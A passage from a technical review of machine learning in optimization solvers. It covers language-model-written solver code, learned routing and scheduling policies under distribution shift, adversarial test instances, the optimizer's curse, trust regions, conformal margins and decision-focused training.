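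The share of correct answers fell by an average of 6.7 percentage points in the 19 DeepSeek programs with unverified bounds. Five of these programs improved noticeably and only four got noticeably worse, but the losses were much larger than the gains. The other two models' programs with such bounds gained 2 to 3 points, and Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex's bounds were usually mathematically correct even though it had not proved them. The programs with bounds were no faster for any of the three models. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the bounds, because the models wrote a whole new program when asked for efficiency and other parts changed too.

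Many answers were wrong even without the request for efficiency. Wang and colleagues examined by hand the twelve OR-Tools problems with the most answers inconsistent with the reference model, and every case came from a mistranslation of the written problem. The most common mistake was leaving out one or two constraints, which accounted for 38% of cases. In another 16%, the language model wrote the standard version of a famous problem instead of the one in the text.

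Hou and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both had language models write code for an exact solver, but the risks were very different. A bad branching function in *LLM4Branch* slows the solver, while a bad bound can make its answer wrong. The efficiency request in the heuristic-trap study suggested both kinds of change, better search orders and tighter bounds.

Wang and colleagues recommend that language models only formulate variables, constraints and objectives, and that someone checks any speed-up separately. The solver can check a bound itself, using the test described earlier for deletions. The limit of one parcel excludes all loads of two or more, and the relaxation of that excluded part immediately gives B and C, worth 31, so the bound is wrong. The correct limit of two parcels excludes only the load of all three, which weighs 16, so the solver rejects that load at once and can keep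 the bound. On large problems, this check can take more time than the bound saves.

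## Experiments with learned routing and scheduling policies on unfamiliar instances

Researchers have also trained networks that produce the whole plan without an exact solver. They call such a network a policy because it determines the next decision in each situation that arises during planning. The appeal of policies is their speed. In one experiment described below, a policy took about 4 seconds on a family of test problems with delivery windows, while a strong classical program took almost 13 minutes.

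### Building a route one stop at a time

Suppose the van from the earlier example has to deliver all three parcels, which weigh 6, 5 and 5, and may return to the depot to reload. Its capacity is 10. The network takes the positions and weights of all stops as input and scores every possible next stop. The program turns the scores into probabilities and picks a stop, often simply the likeliest one. Say it picks A. The van now has 4 units of room, so neither B nor C fits, and the program sets their probabilities to zero, which leaves only the depot. If the program then picks B, C still fits exactly, and the finished plan is depot, A, depot, B, C, depot.

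Jian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRCM*, give the usual formula, in which an allowed stop j with score uⱼ has probability exp(uⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(uₖ) over all allowed stops k. Stops that are not allowed have probability zero.

Engineers call this step masking. It is ordinary code with no learned parts, so it works equally well on unfamiliar problems. On an unfamiliar map, a policy can produce a very long route, but it cannot overload a van if the parcel weights are correct. If the number of trips is limited, masking does not guarantee a plan that delivers every parcel. For example, parcels of 6, 5, 5 and 4 units fit into two vans of capacity 10 as 6 + 4 and 5 + 5. If the policy puts a 5 and the 4 into one van, the remaining 6 and 5 do not fit into the other.

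A learned policy outputs a plan and its length but no bound on how far the plan is from optimal, because it never examines the alternatives. Its probabilities reflect how strongly training favoured each choice and are a poor guide to the length of the finished route. A planner has to run other software to find out how good the plan is.

POMO, a 2020 policy on which many later ones build, learns by trial and error. For each training problem, it builds many plans, and the training procedure makes the choices in shorter-than-average plans more likely. Training doesn't require optimal routes, but the network only learns which choices shorten plans on the kind of map used in training. When solving a new problem, POMO builds one plan from each possible first stop and keeps the shortest. On a map with 100 customers, that makes 100 plans, but they all come from the same network and can all be bad.

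Larger pipelines can use the plan from one of these networks as a starting solution that a classical program improves. In large neighbourhood search, a network can choose which part of the plan to remove or how to rebuild it. Jian and colleagues also mention networks that pick which part of a large problem to work on next, and NeuroLKH, in which learned scores guide a classical search. An exact solver's proof is still valid when the solver starts from a network's plan, but if the vans drive that plan directly, nothing checks its length.

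### Policies trained on uniform maps

*MixRoute* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of routing policies under distribution shift. The team trained its own network, also called MixRoute, on about 65 million problems for each type of routing. In the version with capacity limits, each problem has 100 customers spread evenly over a square, orders of 1 to 9 units, and vans that hold 50 units. The team then tested this network, POMO and several others, without retraining, on 179 shifted settings of 128 problems each.

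For capacity-limited routing, Yi and colleagues measured gaps against LKH3, a classical heuristic that they stopped after 100 trials. LKH3 does not prove optimality, so a network can find better solutions and have a negative gap.

| Change from the training problems | POMO, distance from LKH3 | MixRoute, distance from LKH3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.9% | −1.0% |
| Customers on a regular grid | 1.4% | 1.2% |
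| Different mix of small and large orders | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Customers in clusters | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| Customers in a ring around the depot | 7.1% | −0.9% |
| Customers in vertical stripes | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| Different van capacity | 8.3% | 3.4% |

POMO's small lead over LKH3 on the kind of problem it was trained on depends on how long LKH3 runs. Jian and colleagues found POMO 1.6% to 2.1% worse than their reference on standard problems of the same size. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the individual values.

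On some layouts, the results were much worse than the averages. When all customers lay on a thin ring, POMO's routes were 43% longer than LKH3's. When they lay on two narrow strips, with three quarters on one strip, POMO's routes were 51% longer. MixRoute's routes were 3% shorter than LKH3's on the ring and 1.6% longer on the strips. Yi and colleagues retrained MixRoute four times and got similar results on the six kinds of shift they checked. They tested only one released version of POMO, so its extreme figures may partly reflect that training run.

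A change in vehicle capacity is the most worrying shift because a company can cause it just by buying bigger vans. The 8.3% figure pools problems from five capacities, and the damage depends heavily on the capacity. The table also includes two networks trained on more varied data, one on several kinds of map and the other on many capacities and delivery windows.

| Van capacity | POMO | MixRoute | Trained on several kinds of map | Trained on many capacities |
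|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.9% | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| 80 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 120 | 5.9% | 2.7% | 5.6% | 1.6% |
| 200 | 18.0% | 5.1% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| 250 | 27.5% | 8.8% | 11.7% | 0.8% |

With 100 customers and an average order of 5 units, vans of capacity 50 make about ten trips and vans of capacity 250 make two or three. A policy trained only on short trips does badly on long ones. Training on several kinds of map helps somewhat, but far less than training on many capacities. The network trained on many capacities also has a different design, so the training data may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results suggest that varied training data mainly protects against the kinds of variation it contains. Yi and colleagues found the same with order sizes, where networks trained on several kinds of map did worse than plain POMO.

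Problems with delivery windows are harder for all of these networks. The reference here was HGS, a classical genetic search given ten seconds per problem. POMO was 3.6% behind HGS on its training distribution, and 4% to 6% behind when customers were arranged in stripes, clusters or rings. MixRoute was 3.2% behind without a shift, but fell 12.6% behind when Yi and colleagues changed the window widths to near-exact appointments, very wide windows and a mixture of both. A network that performs well on new maps can therefore still fail when delivery windows become narrower.

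Yi and colleagues also ran the capacity-limited networks on CVRPLIB, a public collection of routing problems with 15 to 1,000 stops. On average, POMO's solutions were 11.8% worse than the best known solutions, and MixRoute's were 7.9% worse. These gaps are larger partly because the best known solutions are better than those from a short LKH3 run, and partly because many of the problems are much bigger than the training problems.

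*Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 344 learned routing methods and retested a selection on unfamiliar problems. Many did worse than two decades-old rules that need no training. Nearest neighbour always drives to the closest remaining customer, and random insertion takes customers in random order and puts each one where it adds the least distance. Ba and colleagues conclude that the usual tests overstate how well learned methods perform.

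### Normalization as a suspected cause

Normalization layers in a neural network rescale the numbers passing through it to keep training stable. POMO uses instance normalization, which works on each problem separately, subtracting each internal quantity's average over all stops and dividing by its spread.

Instance normalization can erase the information that a problem is unusual. Three parcels of 2, 5 and 8 units take up 0.04, 0.10 and 0.16 of a van with capacity 50, and 0.008, 0.020 and 0.032 of a van with capacity 250. After normalization, both lists become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A network that received only these numbers could not distinguish the two vans, although the second holds five times as much. POMO loses less of this information because it normalizes after the network has mixed parcel sizes with positions, and the program separately tracks how much room is left in the van.

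Batch normalization uses averages over many problems, so it preserves differences between them. MixRoute blends three kinds of normalization and learns how much weight to give each one at every stop. Otherwise, it is essentially POMO.

The best evidence that normalization matters comes from experiments that changed only the normalization layer. With instance normalization, POMO's average gap over the shifted capacity-limited problems was 3.17%. The gap was 1.76% with layer normalization, which rescales each stop on its own, 1.41% with no rescaling, and 1.06% with batch normalization. MixRoute's blend reached 0.88%, so most of the improvement came from removing instance normalization and little from the blend. On problems with changed capacities, the gap fell from 8.3% to 4.2% with batch normalization and to 3.4% with the blend.

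Yi and colleagues also measured how far the average internal representation of a problem moves when the problem changes. It barely moved in POMO and moved much more in MixRoute, especially on the shifts where MixRoute had the biggest advantage. They call the link between movement and advantage descriptive, not causal. The evidence is also weak because instance normalization resets the average of each problem, which makes a small movement almost inevitable.

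Ordinary testing on uniform maps would not have revealed the problem, because POMO and MixRoute differ by only 0.1 percentage points there, compared with 49 points on the two uneven strips. The solution-predicting networks of Pu and colleagues showed the same pattern, with nearly equal scores on a familiar problem family and very different scores on auctions.

### Hard problems with known answers

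Measuring a policy's optimality gap normally requires a near-optimal solution for every test problem, which takes a lot of computation. In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) avoid this computation by starting from a problem whose best solution they know and changing it in a way that also reveals the new best solution. They then search for changes of this kind that make the network fail.

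The experiments on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points, add new points. Suppose four customers sit at the corners of a square with 10 km sides, so the best tour is 40 km. A new customer appears 1 km above the midpoint of the bottom side. Visiting it between the two bottom customers adds 0.2 km to the tour. Visiting it between any other pair, including the diagonal pairs, would add at least 1.25 km.

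The best new tour is the old one with the 0.2 km detour, 40.2 km in total. Removing the new customer from any tour leaves a tour of the four corners, which is at least 40 km long, and putting the customer back adds at least 0.2 km wherever it goes. The same argument works for tours of any length, and Geisler and colleagues apply it repeatedly to add several points.

They use a similar trick for satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. The formula "(v₁ or v₂ or not v₃) and (v₁ or v₃)" is true whenever v₁ is true. Adding or deleting other terms leaves the formula satisfiable as long as v₁ stays in both brackets.

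The networks of the time did poorly. NeuroSAT, a network that predicts whether a SAT formula is satisfiable, recognized fewer than half of the satisfiable formulas after targeted changes to only 0.2% of their terms, and fewer than 20% after changes to 5% of the terms. For a network that predicts tours through 20 points, adding five points raised the optimality gap above 2%. This is a mild failure, but it removes most of the reason to use the network, because a simple hand-written insertion rule has a gap of 2.3% on unmodified problems.

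Training NeuroSAT on the altered problems raised its accuracy on attacked formulas only modestly, from 50% to 54% for formulas with 10 to 40 variables and from 39% to 44% for those with 50 to 100 variables.

Later work applied the idea to stronger routing policies. In *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024) showed that POMO also does much worse on crafted problems, and that training it on them makes it worse on ordinary ones. They attribute this to a single network having too little capacity for both. They instead trained several networks together, using another network to assign training problems among them. This improved results on crafted, ordinary and shifted problems, but it requires running several networks for each plan.

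Another attack, ROCO, shortens some roads. This cannot make the best route longer, so if the network's route gets longer, its gap to the best route must have grown. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) extends this line of work to problems with several competing objectives, such as distance and time.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that companies need not fear an attacker who rearranges their customers. The altered problems matter because they are valid problems close to ordinary ones, though it is less clear how often a company would encounter one. Random changes of the same size barely affected NeuroSAT's accuracy on satisfiable formulas, so bad cases are rare if the changes have no pattern. But real changes have patterns, and the strips and bigger vans in the MixRoute tests did far more harm than one would expect from random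 noise.

### Dispatching rules in job shops

In a job shop, each job passes through several machines, and a dispatching rule decides which waiting job a free machine takes next. In the flexible version, a second rule decides which machine a job goes to. The worst-case results described earlier for scheduling with predictions apply to a single machine that can interrupt its jobs, so they do not cover these rules.

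Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation of the Generalisation Ability of Genetic Programming-evolved Scheduling Rules*, tested computer-evolved scheduling rules. The method starts with 500 random formulas, tries them in a simulated shop, and combines and mutates the better ones for 100 generations. A typical resulting rule divides each job's processing time by its importance and runs the job with the lowest value first. Such a formula is readable, like the machine-written branching rules described earlier, but it still comes from data about one kind of shop.

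Zhu and colleagues evolved scheduling rules for one shop size and used them in others, with 5,000 jobs in each case and 30 repetitions. Jobs arrive in batches, and the score is the average lateness weighted by each job's importance, so lower is better.

| Shop in use | Rules evolved for 2 machines | Rules evolved for 10 machines | Rules evolved for 50 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 machines | 639 | 690 | 1,003 |
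| 10 machines | 550 | 381 | 514 |
| 50 machines | 1,036 | 73 | 61 |

In the shop with 50 machines, the rules evolved for two machines caused 17 times as much lateness as the rules evolved for 50, although the results varied widely between repetitions. Jobs in this experiment can have as many steps as there are machines, so a bigger shop also means longer jobs, and the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

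The number of jobs mattered much less, and rules evolved with more jobs did better. In a shop with 100 jobs, rules evolved with 5,000 jobs did 6% better than rules evolved with 100. In a shop with 1,000 jobs, rules evolved with 100 did about 10% worse than rules evolved with 1,000. To explain the difference, Zhu and colleagues argue that more jobs mean more decisions of the same kind, and so more training data, whereas more machines shorten queues and give each job more options, which changes the decisions themselves.

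Evolved scheduling rules can do poorly in a shop of a different size even when the ratio of jobs to machines stays the same. Rules evolved for 2 machines and 1,000 jobs did 2.6 times worse with 20 machines and 10,000 jobs than rules evolved for the larger shop. An earlier study had recommended matching the ratio, but it looked at small shops where all jobs are known in advance.

Neural networks have had mixed results in job-shop scheduling. *BOLT* (2026) trains a policy for shops in which vehicles carry the work between stations. The fleet size and the number of stations can change within the tested ranges without retraining, but a new type of station requires another 3.4 hours of training on a graphics processor. The best pair of hand-written dispatching rules still beat the policy in three tested settings, including one with a single vehicle for 80 products and another with unusually varied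 processing times. A separate program checks that every schedule is feasible, but it cannot detect a slow one.

*DSevolve* (2026) is an exception to the mostly negative results. A language model writes a collection of dispatching rules, and a small trained selector switches between them as conditions in the shop change. The selector was trained only on small shops, but on each of 400 larger problems, with up to 330 jobs, it beat every hand-written rule in the comparison. Its inputs are ratios and normalized differences rather than raw counts, so larger shops produce inputs in a range similar to that of the training inputs. Rescaling thus helped here but hurt POMO, probably because a dispatching rule can work without the absolute size of the shop, while a route planner needs the vehicle's actual capacity.

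Even without a distribution shift, learned schedulers are often further from the optimum than routing policies. *RESCHED* (2026) reports average gaps of 9% to 10% on the training distribution after long training. On public benchmark problems, it performed almost the same as competing learned schedulers, so advantages on familiar problems did not carry over. *Dual Representation Enhanced Diffusion Policy for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) describes poor transfer to unseen problems as a persistent weakness of the field and reports that its own design transfers better than earlier ones.

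### Can a classical search repair a bad plan?

Before using the network's route plan, a company can pass it to a classical improvement program, which tries small changes and keeps a new plan only if it is better. The final plan is never worse than the network's, and with enough time the quality of the starting plan may hardly matter.

Hybrids of learning and search perform well. Hua, Berto and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding for Neural Vehicle Routing*, improved a method in which a network picks customers to remove from the current best plan and the program then puts them back in better places. With the same time limit as HGS, the improved method's routes were 0.3% shorter with 500 customers, 2.5% shorter with 2,000, and 3.8% shorter with 2,000 customers and delivery windows. Policies that build a plan in one pass do much worse. But the hybrid's networks were trained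 on the type of problem they solved, so the comparison doesn't show how well the hybrid recovers when its network misgeneralizes.

*A Benchmark for Maximum Cut* (Nath and Kuhnle, 2024) suggests why a hybrid might be robust, though it studies a different problem. It compares learned and classical methods for splitting a network's points into two groups so that the links between the groups have the largest total weight. Tabu search, a simple classical method that repeatedly moves the point that helps most and then bans it from moving again for a while, beat all but one of the learned methods on both familiar and unfamiliar problems.

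ECO-DQN, one of the losing methods, combines a graph network with search. Nath and Kuhnle replaced its network with a linear regression on two measurements, the gain from moving a point and the time since it last moved, the same two that tabu search uses. On one set of problems, the original reached 96.1% of the best known value, the simplified version 97.3% and plain tabu search 96.7%. If the classical part accounts for most of the performance, a shift that breaks the learned part does little harm, but the learned part was not contributing much to begin with.

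Repair also has limits that more computing time does not always remove. Suppose a policy trained on small vans sends out six half-empty large vans where three would do. Moving a single customer to another van usually makes the plan longer, because the first van still has to drive out and back for its other customers. The saving appears only when a van is empty, so a program that moves one customer at a time and accepts only improvements may never empty one. Large neighbourhood search can avoid this problem by removing a whole route at once. Whether repair gets stuck therefore depends on the improvement program, and the planner cannot tell from the output whether it did.

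## Experiments in which a solver optimizes against learned costs or constraints

Unlike a learned routing policy, an exact solver with learned costs or constraints returns a proof that its plan is optimal, but the proof applies only to the learned problem, which may be wrong. Experiments have also found that the solver tends to pick plans whose costs the model underestimates, because the error makes them look better than plans with accurate estimates.

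### Predicting before the solve, or inside it

In predict-then-optimize, a model predicts the unknown numbers before the solver starts. A delivery company might predict the travel time on each road from the weather and the hour, or each customer's demand from past orders. The solver then treats the predictions as fixed and solves an ordinary optimization problem.

In the other design, the solver's own decisions are inputs to the model. For example, a planner chooses the temperature and size of a furnace batch, and a model trained on old batches predicts how long the batch will take. The prediction changes with every choice the solver considers, so the model has to be part of the optimization problem. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, do this for food aid and chemotherapy. Nobody has a formula for how palatable a food basket is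 or how toxic a combination of drugs will be, so they train a model on records of past baskets and treatments and add its prediction to the problem as a constraint or as part of the objective.

A decision tree is the easiest model to embed. Suppose the tree checks whether the batch weighs more than 40 kg and then whether the furnace is hotter than 900 degrees. Each endpoint of the tree, called a leaf, has a predicted time. The solver gets one 0-or-1 variable per leaf and must set exactly one of them to 1. Choosing a leaf enforces the conditions that lead to it, such as "at most 40 kg". To keep the predicted time under five hours, the planner forbids the leaves with times of five hours or more.

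Neural networks take more work. Most of the networks used here consist of units that compute a weighted sum a of their inputs and output a if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Turner, Chmiela and colleagues (2023), in *PySCIPOPT-ML*, give the standard translation for one unit with output y, a yes-or-no variable z, and known limits L and U on the sum:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ a − L(1 − z), y ≤ Uz.

These constraints force y to equal a when z is 1 and 0 when z is 0. Every unit adds a yes-or-no variable, so large networks make the problem hard to solve. Gurobi and SCIP have packages that write the constraints automatically.

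The translation is mathematically exact, but rounding in the solver can make it inaccurate. In an example from Turner and colleagues, U is a billion, the weighted sum is 0, and the solver accepts 0.000001 as a whole number. The solver can then set z to 0.000001 and y to anything up to 1,000, while the real network outputs 0. Turner and colleagues say this rarely happens in practice, and they offer a formulation that avoids such large constants.

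### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a company has 100 possible plans, each of which would cost exactly 100. A model predicts each plan's cost, with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 5. About two thirds of the predictions are within 5 of the true cost, which most companies would consider good.

The solver picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. If the predictions average 100 with a standard deviation of 5, the lowest of 100 predictions is typically about 87.5, or 2.5 standard deviations below the average. The solver proves that no other plan has a lower predicted cost, so it reports a cost of 87.5, a gap of zero and the status OPTIMAL, although the plan actually costs 100.

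The model has no bias in this example. The gap of 12.5 comes entirely from choosing the lowest prediction, and it grows with the number of plans. The lowest predicted cost would be about 95.8 among three plans and about 83.8 among 1,000. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name of this effect to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler.

The optimizer's curse weakens when some options really are better than others. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) simulated a choice among three options. When all three were equally good, the expected disappointment was 0.85 times the standard deviation of the errors. When neighbouring options differed by one standard deviation, the disappointment was 0.54, and the decision maker picked the best option 73% of the time. When they differed by three standard deviations, the disappointment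 was 0.07. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 for the middle case because of an error in the simulation, so the curse weakens more slowly than they first reported.

In routing, the model predicts the travel time on each road, and the solver adds up the times. If a plan uses 25 roads and each prediction has an independent error of 1, the total has an error of about 5. Two plans that share 20 roads also share most of their errors, so a problem with a quintillion plans has far fewer than a quintillion independent chances to mislead the solver. Errors in the same direction everywhere do even less harm. For example, if every predicted time is 10% too low, the plan will run late, but the ranking of the plans stays the same.

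All the plans so far cost 100, so the company's only loss is an inaccurate budget. It loses money when the model predicts some plans' costs more accurately than others. Suppose the company also has a familiar plan that costs 95, and the model predicts this correctly. The solver will still choose an unfamiliar plan if the model predicts that one costs less than 95. This happens about 40% of the time with three unfamiliar plans and almost always with 100 of them, and the company then pays 100 instead of 95. A solver that considered fewer plans would have done better here.

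Distribution shift creates this situation when, for example, a depot moves. The model's errors are then largest on the roads around the new depot, where it has little data. If it overestimates travel times on some of these roads and underestimates them on others, the solver favors the underestimated ones.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate toward the average, with less reliable estimates pulled further. If true costs and prediction errors both have a standard deviation of 5, each prediction should move halfway to the average. The plan with the lowest predicted cost out of 100 would have a raw prediction of about 82.3 and an adjusted one of 91.1, which is also what it would cost on average. When all estimates are equally reliable, the adjustment corrects the predicted cost but doesn't change which plan is chosen. It improves the choice only when the planner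 knows which estimates are less reliable, and after a shift the planner may not know.

In Go, more search did not repair a learned blind spot. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a neural network to evaluate positions and a tree search to look ahead before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games, although it plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. It leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo's network does not evaluate as in danger, and then captures the ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already added examples of the attack to its training, which stopped the original opponent from winning. But a retrained opponent won 56% of its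 games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 search steps per move, about a thousand times as many as superhuman play requires. Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn produced a program that still lost 42% of its games to the last attacker at that setting. A version with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, lost 78%. The defences did make attacks harder, and more search often helped: one new attacker won 81% of its games at 512 steps and 4% at 4,096. But search does not reliably remove the blind spot, because it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes programs that instead prove the outcome of a local fight. A route planner cannot prove travel times in this way, because nobody knows the real times until the vans drive the routes.

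### Keeping the solver near the data

Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, trained a neural network to predict critics' scores from laboratory measurements of wine, then used a solver to find the measurements with the highest predicted score. In the data, more acidic wines have a lower pH, as chemistry requires, but the solver recommended a wine with high acidity and a high pH. The data contained no such wine, so training never penalized the network for overestimating its score.

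A trust region limits the solver to solutions near the data used to fit a learned model. Maragno and colleagues use the convex hull of the past records, the set of all their weighted averages. If past batches weighed 20, 40 and 60 kg at 800, 900 and 850 degrees, the solver may choose any blend of them, such as 30 kg at 850 degrees. The constraints are linear, but each record adds a variable, so they use column generation to add records only as needed.

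The hull can contain large regions with no data. If a factory has only made very small and very large batches, medium ones still lie inside the hull. Maragno and colleagues offer a more flexible version for such data and a setting that lets the solver go a chosen distance outside the hull. They also guard against the errors of any single model by training several on resampled data and requiring a chosen share of them, such as 90%, to accept the plan.

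Shi and colleagues compared this hull with other regions. They propose a region defined by an isolation forest, a set of trees that split the data at random points. A typical record is close to many others, so separating it takes many splits, while an outlier separates after a few. The constraint requires the solver's choice to reach a deep leaf in every tree.

Shi and colleagues ran their tests on seven mathematical functions whose lowest values they knew. For each function, they drew ten sets of 1,000 noisy samples, fitted three kinds of model, and had a solver minimize each fitted model. The solver used only the fitted model, but because Shi and colleagues knew the true function, they could measure how good the solver's choice was.

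| Trust region | Share of the excess over the true minimum that the region removed | Reduction in the model's error at the chosen point |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 73.0% | 81.6% |
| Learned boundary around the data | 62.1% | 75.2% |
| Limited distance to the nearest records | 58.2% | 62.5% |
| Limited distance to the centre of the data | 46.2% | 52.4% |
| Convex hull | 43.9% | 49.9% |
| Limited distance to the main directions of the data | 21.3% | 23.3% |

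The solver did better without any region than with the isolation forest in only 15 of the 210 cases. A planner could also ignore the model and repeat the decision with the best recorded outcome. On average over the ten datasets, the unrestricted solver beat that rule in 3 of the 21 combinations of function and model, and the solver with the isolation forest beat it in 12.

This experiment favoured trust regions because Shi and colleagues drew the samples around the true minimum, so the data were densest there. In a second experiment, they deleted the samples closest to the minimum. The isolation forest was still the best choice in 14 of 21 combinations, but it could now make the result worse. On one function with a true minimum of −6.55, the solver reached −2.39 using a tree-based model without any region, but only −1.92 with the isolation forest, almost the same as the best past record of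 −1.91. The region that had helped least in the first experiment did best here, at −4.57, because it let the solver cross the gap in the data. A company that insists on familiar plans will therefore sometimes miss better ones, and it can't tell from the solver's output when this has happened.

A trust region also protects against only some kinds of shift. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) defines covariate shift as a change in which inputs occur, while the costs that go with each input stay the same. Trust regions address a related problem, in which the solver picks unusual inputs. They don't help if the relationship between inputs and costs has changed. If the furnace's heating element wears out, a 30 kg batch at 850 degrees is still inside the trust region, but the predicted time is wrong.

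### A safety margin with a probability

A trust region makes bad predictions less likely but gives no estimate of how often the final plan will violate a real constraint. In *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) add a margin based on conformal prediction, the method Clarke and Stellato use for their learned stopping rule.

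Suppose a process must yield at least 50 units per hour. The method has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the yield from the settings.
2. Train another model to predict how large the first model's error is at each setting.
3. On records that neither model has seen, divide each actual error by the predicted error, and find the ratio that about 90% of the records stay below. Say it is 1.8.
4. Require the prediction minus 1.8 times the predicted error to be at least 50.

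A setting with a predicted yield of 53 and a predicted error of 2 fails, because 53 − 3.6 is 49.4, while a setting with a predicted yield of 54 and the same predicted error passes. The solver has to embed only two models, regardless of the number of records.

Ovalle and colleagues tested this on a simulated chemical reactor that turns methane into hydrogen and other products. They trained models on 1,000 noisy runs of the simulator, solved 100 problems with different costs, and ran each solution through the simulator. With the margin, at least 90% of the solutions met the real limit for all four types of model. With a single embedded model and no margin, fewer than 90% did for every type, and the ensemble method of Maragno and colleagues came close to 90% only with neural networks. With neural networks, the margin method's solutions were about 7% worse on average than those of the older methods,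 but it solved the problems about a hundred times faster than the ensembles.

In a second test, on food baskets, the method was again the only one to reach 90%, and its costs differed from the others' by only about 1%. The true palatability of a new basket is unknown, so Ovalle and colleagues used the predictions of a neural network trained on all 5,000 baskets as the ground truth. The test therefore measures agreement with another model, which may itself be wrong about some baskets.

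The guarantee requires an assumption beyond those of ordinary conformal prediction, because a solver does not draw settings at random from the source of the calibration records. It looks for low-cost settings that pass the test, and some of these pass because the model overrates them, as in the optimizer's curse. Ovalle and colleagues therefore assume that, among settings that truly meet the limit, passing the test does not change the probability that the interval (the prediction plus or minus the margin) contains the true value. They found this approximately true in their experiments, but say it could fail if the solver's options cluster where the intervals are unreliable. They also say that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

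Distribution shift undermines the method at an earlier step, calibration. The test problems varied the costs but kept the same reactor. If the catalyst ages, the ratio of 1.8 still describes the old reactor, and the 90% guarantee no longer applies. The planner gets no warning, because the method calculated the intervals before the change and they don't widen. In Ovalle and colleagues' method, a poor model calibrated on current data is less dangerous, because its intervals become so wide that the solver may find no acceptable plan, which a planner would notice.

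### Training on the quality of decisions

Trust regions and margins leave the model unchanged, but developers can also change how they train it. The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) distinguishes prediction-focused training, which rewards accurate predictions, from decision-focused training, which rewards good decisions. The usual measure of a decision is its regret, the difference between its true cost and that of the best decision.

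The two kinds of training can favour different models. In the van example, let two models predict the value of each parcel:

| | Parcel A | Parcel B | Parcel C | Load chosen at capacity 10 | Load chosen at capacity 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 20 | 16 | 15 | B and C, worth 31 | A and B, worth 36 |
| Model with small errors | 26 | 13 | 12 | A, worth 20 | A and B, worth 36 |
| Model with large errors | 20 | 30 | 29 | B and C, worth 31 | B and C, worth 31 |

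If every training problem has a van of capacity 10, decision-focused training selects the model with large errors because that model always leads to the best load. When the company buys a van of capacity 11, the same model leads to a load worth 5 less than the best one, which the more accurate model finds.

Xu, Mou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Geometric Identification in Predict-Then-Optimize Learning* when this ambiguity arises for SPO+, a widely used decision-focused training method. Developers need such a method because a small change in a prediction usually leaves the plan, and therefore the regret, unchanged, so regret gives training almost no direction. In their simplest example, the solver chooses a number between −½ and ½ to minimize that number times a cost between 1 and 2. The best choice is always −½. SPO+ gives its best possible score to every prediction of 1 or more, so a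 prediction of 1,000 scores as well as the true average of 1.5.

Xu and colleagues show that when costs are spread symmetrically around their average, SPO+ recovers the average exactly if every relevant change in the costs would make the old decision wrong in some training cases. If the training data contain no close decisions in some direction, the predictions can drift in that direction without penalty. Xu and colleagues do not prove that recovering the average improves decisions after a shift, leaving it as a hypothesis to test.

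Lee, Jin and Lee (2026) ran such a test in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*. They trained models to predict the cost of 40 links in a small road grid, always for trips from the top left to the bottom right, then used the same models for trips from the bottom left to the top right. In another task, they trained models to predict the values of 100 items for a knapsack that could hold half of the items' total weight, then changed the capacity. The table shows average regret, as a percentage of the best value, in the setting where costs were hardest to predict.

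| Training method | Roads, same trip | Roads, new trip | Knapsack, same capacity (50%) | Knapsack, capacity 30% | Knapsack, capacity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of predictions | 15.4 | 14.0 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| SPO+ | 4.4 | 43.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| LAVA, another decision-focused method | 6.2 | 123.4 | 1.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Method of Lee and colleagues | 4.2 | 21.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

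SPO+ had less than a third of the regret of ordinary accuracy training on the original trip, but three times as much on the new one. Even in the easiest setting, where every method had a regret below 1% on the original trip, SPO+'s regret rose to 9.4% on the new trip, while accuracy training's stayed at 0.14%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the decision-focused methods memorized good routes instead of learning the costs of the roads. That fits the design of the test, because the new trip runs between the other two corners of the grid, which the best route for the original trip rarely passes through.

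Decision-focused training was much more robust on the knapsack problem. With a tighter capacity, SPO+ still had less than half the regret of accuracy training, and its regret was higher only when nearly all the items fit. The same items compete for space when the capacity changes, so a model that ranks them well remains useful.

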